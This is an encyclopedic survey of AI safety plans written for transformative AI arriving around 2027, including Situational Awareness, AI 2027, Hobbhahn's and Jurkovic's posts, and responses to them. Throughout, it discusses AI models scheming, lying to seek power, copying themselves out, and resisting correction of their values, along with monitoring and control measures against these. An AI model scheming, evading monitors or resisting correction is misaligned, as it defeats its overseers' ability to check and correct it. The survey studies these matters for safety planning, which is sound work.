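# AI safety plans written for transformative AI arriving around 2027

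## What a short-timeline plan is, and how the genre arose

A short-timeline plan is a set of measures against the dangers of advanced AI, written on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive within about three years. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and a "timeline" is a forecast of when AI of a given level will arrive. Four works published between June 2024 and April 2025 shaped the genre: Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024); Nikola Jurkovic's forum post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024); Marius Hobbhahn's forum post *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025); and *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month story by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. All four take seriously the possibility that AI will begin to do the work of the people who build it in 2027.

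### The terms

Writers define transformative AI differently. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Holden Karnofsky meant AI powerful enough to bring the world into a qualitatively different future, and he had in mind systems that could automate essentially all the work behind scientific and technological progress. Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, AI that could take over any job a person can do remotely, including AI research. Hobbhahn's threshold is narrower still, an AI that can replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss of ability. Most short-timeline plans use a threshold close to his.

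The related terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe levels of ability rather than effects on the world. The Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter that AGI is broad, doing well across a wide range of mental tasks as people do. Superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them.

The plans focus on AI systems that can do AI research because these could make the step from AGI to superintelligence short. A company could run many of them at once, and every improvement they found would make the next generation of researchers better. People in the field call the result an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of AGIs to compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, a gain of more than 100,000-fold. Hobbhahn mentions an argument by the researcher Tamay Besiroglu that hardware limits might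 slow the process. He accepts that they might, but still finds self-improvement through software alone plausible.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A company can write down the rules and goals it wants and train a model on them, but, as Kokotajlo and colleagues point out, it cannot look inside the model afterwards to check whether the training worked. It can only watch how the model behaves, which can be misleading. An AI system is scheming if it pursues its own aims while hiding this from the people who oversee it. Punishing a model whenever it schemes may stop the scheming or may just teach the model to hide it better, and Hobbhahn thinks researchers could know far more than they do about when each happens.

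The chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts, may show why the model does what it does. It is legible if people can read it and faithful if it gives the model's real reasons, and it can be legible without being faithful. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without any of the safeguards its developer put around it.

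### Forecasts, scenarios and plans

A forecast gives a date or a probability, a scenario tells a dated story of how events might unfold, and a plan recommends action. A planner may well think the date the plan assumes is unlikely. Karnofsky, for example, put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10% and the chance by 2060 at about half in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). A year later he wrote out what a company should do if transformative AI were twelve months away. Hobbhahn does expect AI to match a top researcher by 2027, but he says there should be a plan as long as readers give his dates more than about a 10% chance. A missed date therefore discredits a forecaster more than a planner, unless the planner used up resources on the early date that a later one would have required.

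*AI 2027* shows how easily readers slip from one of these to another. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks evidence that its newest model is working against it. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the company keeps racing and one in which it slows down and humans keep control. Readers looking for advice will naturally take the happier ending as a recommendation, so the authors placed a notice at the fork saying that the slowdown ending "is not a recommendation". They think slowing down is better than racing, but they do not endorse many of the other choices in either branch, and they promised separate proposals that would look quite different.

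Some readers understandably mistook the slowdown ending of "AI 2027" for a plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by asking what would most likely leave humans in control, given the same starting point, which is nearly the question a planner would ask. But a realistic scenario has to include the mistakes people would likely make, while a plan need not. Other readers thought the authors were sure of the date in the title. In November 2025 the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year in their estimates, but that their medians, the years by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were somewhat later.

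Aschenbrenner also blurs the line between prediction and recommendation. He predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and he argues that no start-up can handle superintelligence. Because he both predicts and recommends a government project, it can be hard to tell whether a given piece of evidence supports the prediction or the recommendation.

### Three forerunners

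Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, published on 29 August 2022, worked through what he called a nearcast. This is an attempt to answer strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives very soon, in a world much like the present one. The exercise is attractive because the near case is the easiest to picture and leaves the least time to improvise.

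Karnofsky imagined a company, Magma, with good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It has six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy such a system. For the exercise, he also adopted the researcher Ajeya Cotra's argument that the most direct training method, rewarding an AI for whatever human judges approve of, would by default produce systems that try to overpower humanity. Magma may therefore cause a catastrophe itself if it builds and deploys the AI, but a less careful company may cause one if Magma holds back.

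Karnofsky proposed that Magma build AI systems safe enough to help with the problem. They could do alignment research, patch security holes that a hostile AI would exploit, and help governments detect dangerous systems and agree on limits. To build such systems, Magma would have to make sure its human judges were not rewarding clever deception, test the systems in situations very different from their training, and look for signs of dishonesty in their internal workings. It could have AI systems with different incentives check one another. It would also collect evidence of danger in case it had to argue for everyone to slow down. He judged the risk serious but not inevitable. Much of his list reappears in the plans of 2024 and 2025, but with less room for delay. The company in Hobbhahn's post will accept a delay of three months at most.

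*Introducing Superalignment*, published by OpenAI on 5 July 2023, set out a similar idea with a deadline. It gave a new team four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human level, then run it on a vast scale to align stronger systems. To align that first researcher, OpenAI proposed to use AI systems to help people judge work too hard for them to judge unaided, to search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious internals, and to train some models to be misaligned on purpose to see whether its tests caught them. The company admitted that it had no solution yet and that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence. The four years were a target for research, and OpenAI said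 only that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

The team lasted ten months. On 14 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist and the team's co-leader, was leaving. The other co-leader, Jan Leike, left the same week and complained in public that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the company had put too little computing power into the problem. The separate team was gone by 17 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply with its other research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that there was a lot more to do, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety.

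It is less clear how much of the 20% the team received. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it never got anything close to that share. One of them said nobody had ever explained whether the promise meant an equal portion each year or most of it in the fourth year. These sources were anonymous, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account.

The idea of an automated alignment researcher remained central to later plans after the team ended, and some resentment remained too. OpenAI's announcement lists Aschenbrenner as a contributor. Kokotajlo joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that August on his departure and those of other safety researchers. Former OpenAI employees therefore wrote all or part of two of the four main works. The episode is also relevant to any plan that relies on a company keeping its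 promises. Hobbhahn includes trustworthy leaders in a list of further assumptions that he does not elaborate, although this is a large assumption.

*The Checklist*, dated 3 September 2024, gives the personal views of Bowman, who leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, another leading developer. He stressed that nothing in it committed the company. He expected transformative AI "this decade" if it is possible at all, so *The Checklist* is only loosely a short-timeline plan, but it divides the work into stages as later plans would. In his plan, before transformative AI arrives, the developer must align its systems well enough to get a great deal of useful work from them, surround them with safeguards that would hold even if the systems were trying to do harm, and protect the model weights. The AI systems then do much of the remaining safety research. By the time they are broadly superhuman,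 it is too late to recover from major errors.

Bowman ranked staying close to the frontier of AI development high among the early duties, perhaps highest, arguing that safety work needs access to the best models. That may be true, but it is also an argument that a company competing at the frontier would welcome from its safety staff.

One commenter on *The Checklist* raised two objections that recur throughout the later debate. The first was that Bowman's security target, defending against all but the most sophisticated state attacks, was too weak for a model that could speed up AI research more than fivefold, because the strongest states would want to steal it. The second was that Bowman had described no end state that readers could evaluate. The commenter preferred to stop at roughly human-level AI for perhaps five years or more, and added that officials in a hurry may well use whatever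 plans people have already written. If so, these documents carry more weight than their format suggests. By 2025, researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog thought it unlikely that anyone would understand alignment well enough in time.

### Why the plans came when they did

Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, Jurkovic on 22 December 2024, Hobbhahn in the first days of January 2025, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors in April 2025. Jurkovic drew on workshops with about 50 participants, and his median estimate at the time was three years until AGI. In later notes on the same post, he moved the date to the end of 2029 and then back to about the end of 2027.

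Short-timeline plans arose partly because of technical progress. In the autumn and winter of 2024, OpenAI presented o1 and o3, "reasoning models" that work through a problem in a long chain of thought before they answer. Hobbhahn had thought there was about a 30% chance that using computing power effectively at the time of answering would be an obstacle to AGI. The two models convinced him that it probably would not be. Much of the reasoning also now happened in words that people could apparently read, which gave planners something new to protect.

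Reasoning models don't fully explain why the genre arose. Aschenbrenner wrote before o1 came out and argued from trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year. Hobbhahn took his dates broadly from Kokotajlo, who had defended them for years. o1 and o3 removed an objection to short timelines for people already inclined to expect AGI soon.

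Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These executives have products to sell and money to raise. Hobbhahn acknowledges this, but answers that they see new results before the public does, and that people who have left the companies, with less reason to exaggerate, still give short timelines. The second answer is weaker than it seems, because people who leave an AI company over its handling of AGI are likely to have expected AGI soon in the first place.

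AI companies said they might build AGI within a few years, but Hobbhahn complained that none had published a detailed plan for doing so safely. He welcomed their responsible scaling policies, which set out what precautions a developer will take as its models grow more capable, but found them too coarse. He called the lists by Karnofsky and Bowman insufficient for the stakes, while granting that neither man had meant to write a full plan. He described his own plan as a "low-effort post" and suggested a prize for a better one. Others took up the invitation, and forum posts that link to his include one from July 2025 about a contest for better AGI safety plans and one from March 2026 titled "AI Safety Has 12 Months Left".

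In his post, Hobbhahn assumed that nobody would stop racing and that no major treaty or law would arrive in time. A commenter pointed out that these assumptions led him to leave out work that might make governments act, such as briefing senior officials or preparing ways to verify an agreement. The commenter thought the assumptions reasonable but wanted to see plans that began from the opposite ones.

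Hobbhahn framed the problem as a request for a plan from a company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027, will carry out whatever plan he gives it, and will not wait more than three months. A president, or a young researcher choosing a first job, would face the same question of which measures can still matter if about three years remain.

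## A government project: "Situational Awareness"

Aschenbrenner thinks AI companies should not be left to carry out such a plan. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts and recommends a government project, which he calls the Project, that would take over the work. He worked on alignment at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says he was fired because he asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays, so he stood to gain if investors came to share his forecast.

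### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner dates the political steps as well as the technical ones, most of them in the chapter *IV. The Project*.

| When | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | AI beats people with doctorates at solving problems and earns large technology companies over $100 billion a year |
| 2026–27 | Officials in Washington ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI |
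| By the end of 2027 | AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, which is what he means by AGI |
| 2027–28 | A government project is under way |
| 2028–29 | The intelligence explosion |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner reaches the 2027 date by extending a trend. He compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student. Between the two models, "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He expects it to grow by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5, and so expects another jump in ability of similar size.

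The best guess in "Situational Awareness", about 5 orders of magnitude, is somewhat generous. "Situational Awareness" expects about 2 of these to come from better algorithms, so the other 3 must come from computing power. That would take a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more, which the paper calls only plausible.

He also expects progress from "unhobbling", the removal of obvious handicaps from models. In mid-2024 a model could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he equates to a few minutes of human thought. A model that could keep going for millions of tokens might do months' worth of work. The reasoning models OpenAI presented a few months later were a step in this direction, which supports his argument.

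The time between AGI and superintelligence depends on how much bottlenecks slow the AI researchers down. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner identifies computing power for experiments as the most important limit, because the AI researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He argues that they could use it at least ten times more effectively by choosing experiments well and avoiding bugs. The last tenth of a researcher's job might also be hard to automate, and he allows a year or two for that. His estimate that about a million times as much labour would speed up research tenfold does sound modest, but it rests partly on an informal poll of colleagues at AI companies, who thought they could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

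### How the Project would work

Aschenbrenner imagines the Project as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the large cloud providers. It need not involve nationalising any company, and he compares it to the Department of Defense's relationship with contractors such as Boeing. The AI companies would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and the core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure site.

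A government chain of command would replace chief executives and company boards. Aschenbrenner regards superintelligence as a weapon comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and thinks a chief executive with sole control of it could plausibly overthrow the government. He trusts courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, since these checks have held up for hundreds of years. He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, presumably referring to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. He suggests that the Senate confirm the Project's key officials, so that Congress knows more about it than it did about the Manhattan Project. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did with the 707 after building bombers for the military.

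### Security, safety and the lead over China

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone would nearly justify the Project. In *Lock Down the Labs*, he warns that if China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, it could start its own and erase the American lead. In the short run, he worries more about algorithmic secrets. He estimates that having them could be equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much computing power, and an employee could give away many of them in a short conversation.

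Aschenbrenner thinks companies could stop ordinary industrial spying if they tried, as some trading firms do, but that a determined intelligence service would be much harder to stop. He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project would bring the chance down to single digits. The government can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, and draw on the National Security Agency's expertise, which companies lack.

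This is a good argument for government help with security but a weaker one for a merger, because the government already vets staff and guards secrets at defence contractors that compete with one another. By Aschenbrenner's own forecast, a project that began in 2027 or 2028 would also come after the first thefts. He warned in June 2024 that key breakthroughs would leak within 12 to 24 months, and that securing weights would probably take years of preparation. He recognises the problem, and wants companies to tighten security at once and the government to step in sooner than he expects it to.

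His military argument in *Situational Awareness* starts with the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition suffered 292 deaths and Iraq at least 20,000. If superintelligence produced a century of military progress in less than a decade, a lead of a year or two might be as decisive. He thinks it could even allow the leader to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. He takes China seriously as a competitor because it can make adequate chips, add electricity supply much faster than the United States, and steal the algorithms.

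The size of the lead also matters for safety. Aschenbrenner expects that with a two-month lead, the United States would race through the intelligence explosion without stopping. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months in the middle to check its alignment work. Rival American companies would have to coordinate such a pause, since any company that paused alone would fall behind, whereas a merged project could decide to pause on its own. His whole safety plan therefore depends on keeping the lead, which the United States would lose if someone stole the weights.

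### Alignment by muddling through

Aschenbrenner says he is no "doomer". He thinks alignment is solvable, and in *IIIc. Superalignment* he describes how he expects developers to muddle through it. The main method in 2024 was to reward a model for answers that human judges approve of, which fails once people can no longer judge the answers. If an AI wrote a million lines of code in a programming language it had invented, no human rater could tell whether the code contained a back door.

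Researchers would begin by aligning systems only somewhat smarter than people, with AI assistants helping the human judges, as OpenAI had proposed. They could also study whether a model that learns to be honest on questions people can check remains honest on questions they can't. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI had studied a version of this by using a small model to supervise a larger one, and found that the larger model closed only part of the gap between the two. He also hoped for "lie detectors" that would examine a model's internal activity, and for simple ways to keep its chain of thought legible and faithful.

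Developers would then have millions of these systems align their successors, again much as OpenAI had planned. He writes that companies should be willing to commit a large fraction of their computing power to this work during the intelligence explosion. After each tenfold increase in the systems' effective compute, developers would need very high confidence in their methods before continuing.

"Situational Awareness" also proposes other defences in case alignment fails. Developers would keep the systems on computers isolated from outside networks, perhaps use as much computing power to monitor them as to run them, and remove biology and chemistry from their training data. They would also delay, for as long as possible, rewarding models purely for results on long tasks, because models may learn to lie or seek power if doing so gets results. That delay is hard to reconcile with the forecast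 that the agents of the near future will come out of much the same kind of training.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges the plan's weaknesses, and in a footnote he calls muddling through "in some sense a terrible plan". The automated researchers might be dishonest about their alignment results, and alignment may be harder to automate than other AI research because it has fewer trustworthy measures of success. He also complained that no company had shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety. He argues that relying on start-ups is closer to praying for the best, though he doesn't claim that a government would certainly do better.

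### What he rejects and what he keeps

Aschenbrenner thinks many proposals for AI governance, including licences for advanced models and safety standards, are a category error. He says regulation may be appropriate if AI develops slowly, but managing an intelligence explosion would be more like fighting a war, with life-and-death decisions made on ambiguous evidence. He does not explain why a government too slow to regulate AI companies could merge them in time.

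He calls the hope for a safety treaty with China "fanciful". Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. If they had agreed to go down to zero, a country that secretly built a few bombs could have dominated the other. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be like disarming to zero, because a cheater who got a few months ahead might stay ahead for good.

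"Situational Awareness" still gives diplomacy a large role. It proposes a pact among democracies like the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their countries' work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against others without each other's consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain.

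Aschenbrenner accepts international agreements that follow from American primacy but rejects those that would replace it. He proposes offering other countries, democratic or not, a deal like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against these countries. In return, the countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. China would get its offer once it was clear that the United States would win.

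He insists that his main claim, that a government project is coming, is descriptive. The claim had some early support. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) noted in *The Manhattan Trap*. By October 2026 the leading AI companies were still competing with one another, but his deadline had not passed.

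Aschenbrenner's recommendation depends heavily on his descriptive claim. He compares the Project at length with superintelligence built by start-ups, but hardly at all with a world in which governments agree not to build it. He does not think that world is an option, so the remaining questions are how early the Project starts, which allies join and whether its leaders are competent.

### The Manhattan Trap

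Katzke and Futerman accept the two premises behind the case for racing to superintelligence, but argue that they are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this and act above all to survive. The case for racing needs both premises because it assumes an advantage to being first and rivals who would compete for it.

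If both are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its existence, and a limited attack on the data centres may look safer than waiting. Katzke and Futerman find only three exceptions. China might not understand the stakes, but then the United States has no reason to race. The United States might hide the project, but it could hardly conceal so much construction and electricity use. Or China might expect to win, but that would mean the race is close and the United States has no lead that would give it time for safety work. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the weights has more reason to attack the data centres.

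Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the incentives for first strikes will be tremendous, and he wants a deal with China partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. The deal is probably the weakest point in his plan. He would offer it when American victory was clear, which is when China would have most to fear. China would also have to trust a promise of non-interference from a country that could soon break it at will.

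Katzke and Futerman argue that the premises also make it more likely that developers would lose control. If progress were gradual, rivals would catch up or intervene before anyone had a decisive advantage. A decisive advantage therefore requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves developers the least time to find out whether their methods still work. Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger but answers that a lead would give developers the time they need. That is true only if the lead survives espionage and the people in charge use that time to be cautious.

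Their third objection is that a system able to defeat any foreign army could also help the few people who controlled it seize power at home. Aschenbrenner makes this argument against chief executives, but it applies to presidents too. He relies on generals to refuse illegal orders, yet he warns that a robotic army could obey a dictator perfectly and end the risk of a coup. An American robotic army would be no more likely to refuse illegal orders unless someone designed it to.

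Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

If *p* is the probability that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A state should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect.

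This result depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2 points. If it were worth 9, *p* would have to be above one half, and if it were worth more than 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also give a less reassuring example, in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the risks of war and the loss of democracy make racing much more dangerous than 10%. Their main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is about how bad it would be to win the race.

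They are also optimistic about checking an agreement, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that other countries could see and distinguish from civilian AI. They admit that this could change if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required, and Aschenbrenner expects enormous gains in algorithmic efficiency. He also expects pressure to run the automated researchers on the computers that otherwise serve models to users, which would make a forbidden project harder to identify.

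### Doubts about the prize, the date and the project itself

Military superiority wins fewer wars than the Gulf War example suggests. The United States had overwhelming technological superiority in Afghanistan, spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, and withdrew in 2021 as the Taliban returned to power. Most wars are limited, and political will often matters more than weapons. Aschenbrenner could answer that he fears a struggle for survival, in which neither side would limit itself. But preparing for that struggle may help bring it about. If the United States treats every advance in AI as a military threat, China has good reason to do the same, and other states may band together against a country that openly seeks dominance. Governments have some choice about which uses of AI they treat as matters of national security, and Aschenbrenner mostly discounts that choice when he talks of inevitability.

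In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the website Lawfare two months after the essays came out, Kannegieter (2024) instead questioned the date, arguing that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed further scrutiny. Aschenbrenner had conceded in *Situational Awareness* that his error bars were large and that progress could stall as developers ran out of internet text for training. A later date would leave most of his argument about China and security intact, but it would weaken his argument against regulation, because he thinks regulation may suit a slower world.

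A government project might not be secure even with the best guards. As *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) points out, much of the manufacturing and packaging of AI chips takes place in Taiwan, and existing supply chains could bring Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices into the project's data centres. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years. Aschenbrenner calls for extreme scrutiny of hardware suppliers, but that would also take time, and his schedule leaves little for it.

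He also complained that hardly anyone had worked out how to organise a competent project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) begins to address this. Such a project would need to keep assessing whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, remain able to abandon rapid development if the evidence was bad, and plan from the beginning for the world after AGI. Staff would report at regular intervals, when training passed set levels of computing power, and when they detected a worrying new ability. They would have formal ways to dissent and stronger whistleblower protection. Crossing a defined risk threshold would halt development, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

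Some of these features would be hard to reconcile with the Project as Aschenbrenner describes it. He wants rigid separation of information, constant monitoring of staff and the threat of prison for leaks. Under those rules, a worried researcher might not know enough to object, or might be afraid to. The leaders would have the power to pause, but each month of pause would shorten the lead over China that the Project is meant to protect.

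## Measures inside the AI companies: the forum posts of 2024 and 2025

A government that took over AI development in 2027 or 2028, as Aschenbrenner expects, would inherit whatever security and alignment work the AI companies had already done. Two forum posts from the winter of 2024–25 deal with that earlier work. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, advises an imagined company that will accept a delay of at most three months. Nikola Jurkovic wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* mainly for people deciding what to do with their next three years.

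Anthropic soon forecast a timeline similar to that of Hobbhahn's hypothetical company. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* reports this forecast but casts doubt on the date.

Hobbhahn and Jurkovic expected similar technical progress. Jurkovic defined AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. Hobbhahn's dates are medians, and he thought AI might match a top researcher as early as the end of 2025.

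| Year | Hobbhahn | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI does machine-learning engineering tasks that take a person two to four hours, and sometimes modest research | By December, AI does most two-hour software tasks competently |
| 2026 | AI does eight-hour engineering tasks, and sometimes research good enough for a leading conference | AI does coding tasks that take several days, and the US government locks down the AI companies late in the year |
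| 2027 | AI can replace a top researcher | AI agents do most of the companies' work, and AGI arrives by December |
| 2028 | Companies run 10,000 to a million automated researchers | By December, people can no longer contribute to technical research |
| 2029–30 | Robots improve greatly, then billions of superhuman AIs work throughout society | Superintelligence arrives around mid-2029 |

Jurkovic's date for superintelligence seems late for someone who expects AGI in 2027. He explained in a comment that he had allowed for treaties, pauses, sabotage and war.

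### Two goals and four assumptions

Hobbhahn wants a company to achieve two things by the time AI can replace a top researcher. He thinks that without them, the default outcome is catastrophe.

One measure is to keep the model weights and algorithmic secrets safe. He asks for SL4 or higher on a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research institute. If a thief takes the weights, or the model copies itself out of the company, most other safety work loses its value. He also wants to stop people inside the company from retraining a model on a large scale without permission.

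The other goal is for the first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, not to be "successfully scheming". The company can meet this goal with a model that isn't scheming, or with one that is scheming but can't succeed.

Once a company has such an AI, Hobbhahn would use it mostly for safety research. He hopes it could do a hundred years of human work in less than a year, and that the results would help the company align the next model. He pictures one or a few projects, almost certainly American, protected by the US government and military, with the best models withheld from the public. This plan relies on a lot of government help, although he otherwise expects the government to do little. He rules out only major treaties and large new laws.

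Besides his assumption about governments, he makes three others. He assumes that nobody makes a breakthrough in aligning superhuman systems, in interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) or in supervising work that is too hard for people to judge. He also assumes that companies will have somewhat better versions of the tools they had in January 2025, and that AGI will descend from existing language models, although its reasoning may no longer be readable.

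Hobbhahn calls these assumptions conservative, which is true of the ones about research and government. The assumption about the type of model is more of a convenience, since a new type of AI could make most of his measures useless.

### What cannot wait

Hobbhahn compares his whole plan to fitting a car with brakes before anyone has thought about seatbelts. He divides his measures into two layers and considers everything in Layer 1 absolutely required. The Layer 1 measures directly serve his two goals, and companies could begin all of them with existing tools.

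Readable reasoning comes first because the rest of the layer depends on it. If a model's chain of thought is legible and faithful, the company can rely mainly on monitoring, with containment as a backup. Otherwise, it has to reverse the two.

Hobbhahn would accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses, and up to five times where the stakes are high, to keep reasoning readable. He wants companies to put less effort into designs such as Meta's Coconut, in which a model reasons in numerical states rather than words. One commenter predicted that such designs would eventually perform much better than reasoning in words, though perhaps not by 2027. If so, staying with words could cost far more than Hobbhahn would accept.

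Another commenter asked how anyone could know whether the written reasoning gives the model's real reasons. Hobbhahn agreed that common sense could not settle this. He suggested comparing a model's results with and without written reasoning, or changing the logic of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. He thought many safety strategies depended on the result, and wanted companies to build hundreds of such tests.

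Monitoring ranks high because it takes little compute and, in his view, is neglected. A small, fast model can check what a larger one writes and does. Probes, which are simple calculations on a model's internal activity, use so little compute that a company could run thousands at once. The monitors would look for signs that a model was hiding a goal, trying to gain resources or access, or pursuing the same aim across many separate tasks.

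Most of the difficulty is engineering. Someone has to collect good training examples and tune the monitors to catch serious cases without constant false alarms. Hobbhahn proposes that every company have a full team for this, focused on the AI agents working inside the company rather than on public chatbots. A commenter pointed out that a company can already speed up a large model by having a small one draft its text, and that it could also train the small model to flag scheming at almost no extra running cost.

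In containment, which people in the field call control, a company assumes the worst case, that the model is scheming and its written reasoning won't show it. The company then looks for ways to use the model that limit the harm it could do. Redwood Research developed this approach. Hobbhahn wanted a hundred times as much of this work, and he wanted companies to apply it to their most advanced systems. Researchers usually test the safeguards by having one team attack what another has built, and he thought the rules of these exercises needed more care. Attackers who know everything about the defences will almost certainly win, and if that is the realistic case, companies need to find out early.

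Companies also need to know why models scheme, and how often. Hobbhahn suggested examining 100 million real responses, which only a company with that much user data could do. He also wanted companies to decide in advance when they would keep using a model caught scheming, when they would retrain it, and when they would discard it.

Layer 1 includes evaluations, which test what models can do and what they tend to do, because without them nobody could tell whether monitoring and containment were working. Hobbhahn guessed that building the tests would take at least as much work as devising the safeguards. Companies had mostly tested abilities, and he wanted them to pay much more attention to tendencies, for example by giving a model a tempting opportunity to seek power.

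Security is one of his two goals, but he says he is not an expert and has less to propose here. He would treat RAND's recommendations as the default, though he doubts that any company could carry out everything required for SL5 in two or three years. Some measures take years to develop and will be ready only if a company starts long before it needs them, but they will seem unnecessary until it is about to automate its research.

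### What he ranks lower

Layer 2 contains measures that Hobbhahn considered important but less urgent, including better alignment. He thought the existing methods had worked better than he expected in about 2020. In some experiments, models had adopted the values of being helpful, honest and harmless so firmly that they were willing to scheme for them. He saw this as evidence that training shapes models more deeply than some people had thought, but also as a new problem, because developers need to be able to correct a model's values.

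He also noticed that training a model to resist users who try to trick it into harmful behaviour may make the model harder for developers to correct. A model that only trusted staff use might not need that training. Hobbhahn doesn't say exactly why he ranks alignment methods below monitoring. The reason may be his assumption that no alignment method will be reliable enough by 2027, which would mean a company first needs ways to catch the methods' failures.

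He puts fundamental research in Layer 2 because waiting for it to succeed would be too risky. He thinks it should continue, and that its results could support other evidence that a model is safe. He wonders whether researchers with so little time should write a hundred project proposals for AI systems to carry out later, though he admits he hasn't thought this through.

He wants companies to explain their plans first to their own decision-makers, including how much risk the leaders are prepared to take. They would then explain the plans to outside experts, under confidentiality agreements if necessary, and finally to the public. He thinks companies owe the public a good deal of detail, but he doesn't expect them to provide it.

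The last item is safety culture. Hobbhahn thinks a few decisions, made quickly and under great pressure, may determine how AI turns out. He wants the kind of discipline found only in the military, if anywhere, and thinks AI companies probably cannot develop it in time. He would settle for leaders who agree beforehand on what evidence would make them pause, and who look for that evidence. Otherwise a company should assume that it can't trust most of its employees' judgement and restrict what they can do. These restrictions would not protect against poor judgement by the company's leaders.

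### Before and after automation

Jurkovic divides the period into two eras. In the first, 2025 and 2026, people still do most of the work at AI companies. Their main task is to find safe ways to hand research over to AI agents and ways to tell whether the safeguards are good enough. They also need to prepare to pause, and to persuade others to pause, if nobody can show that continuing would be safe. He expects this to get harder as the race intensifies.

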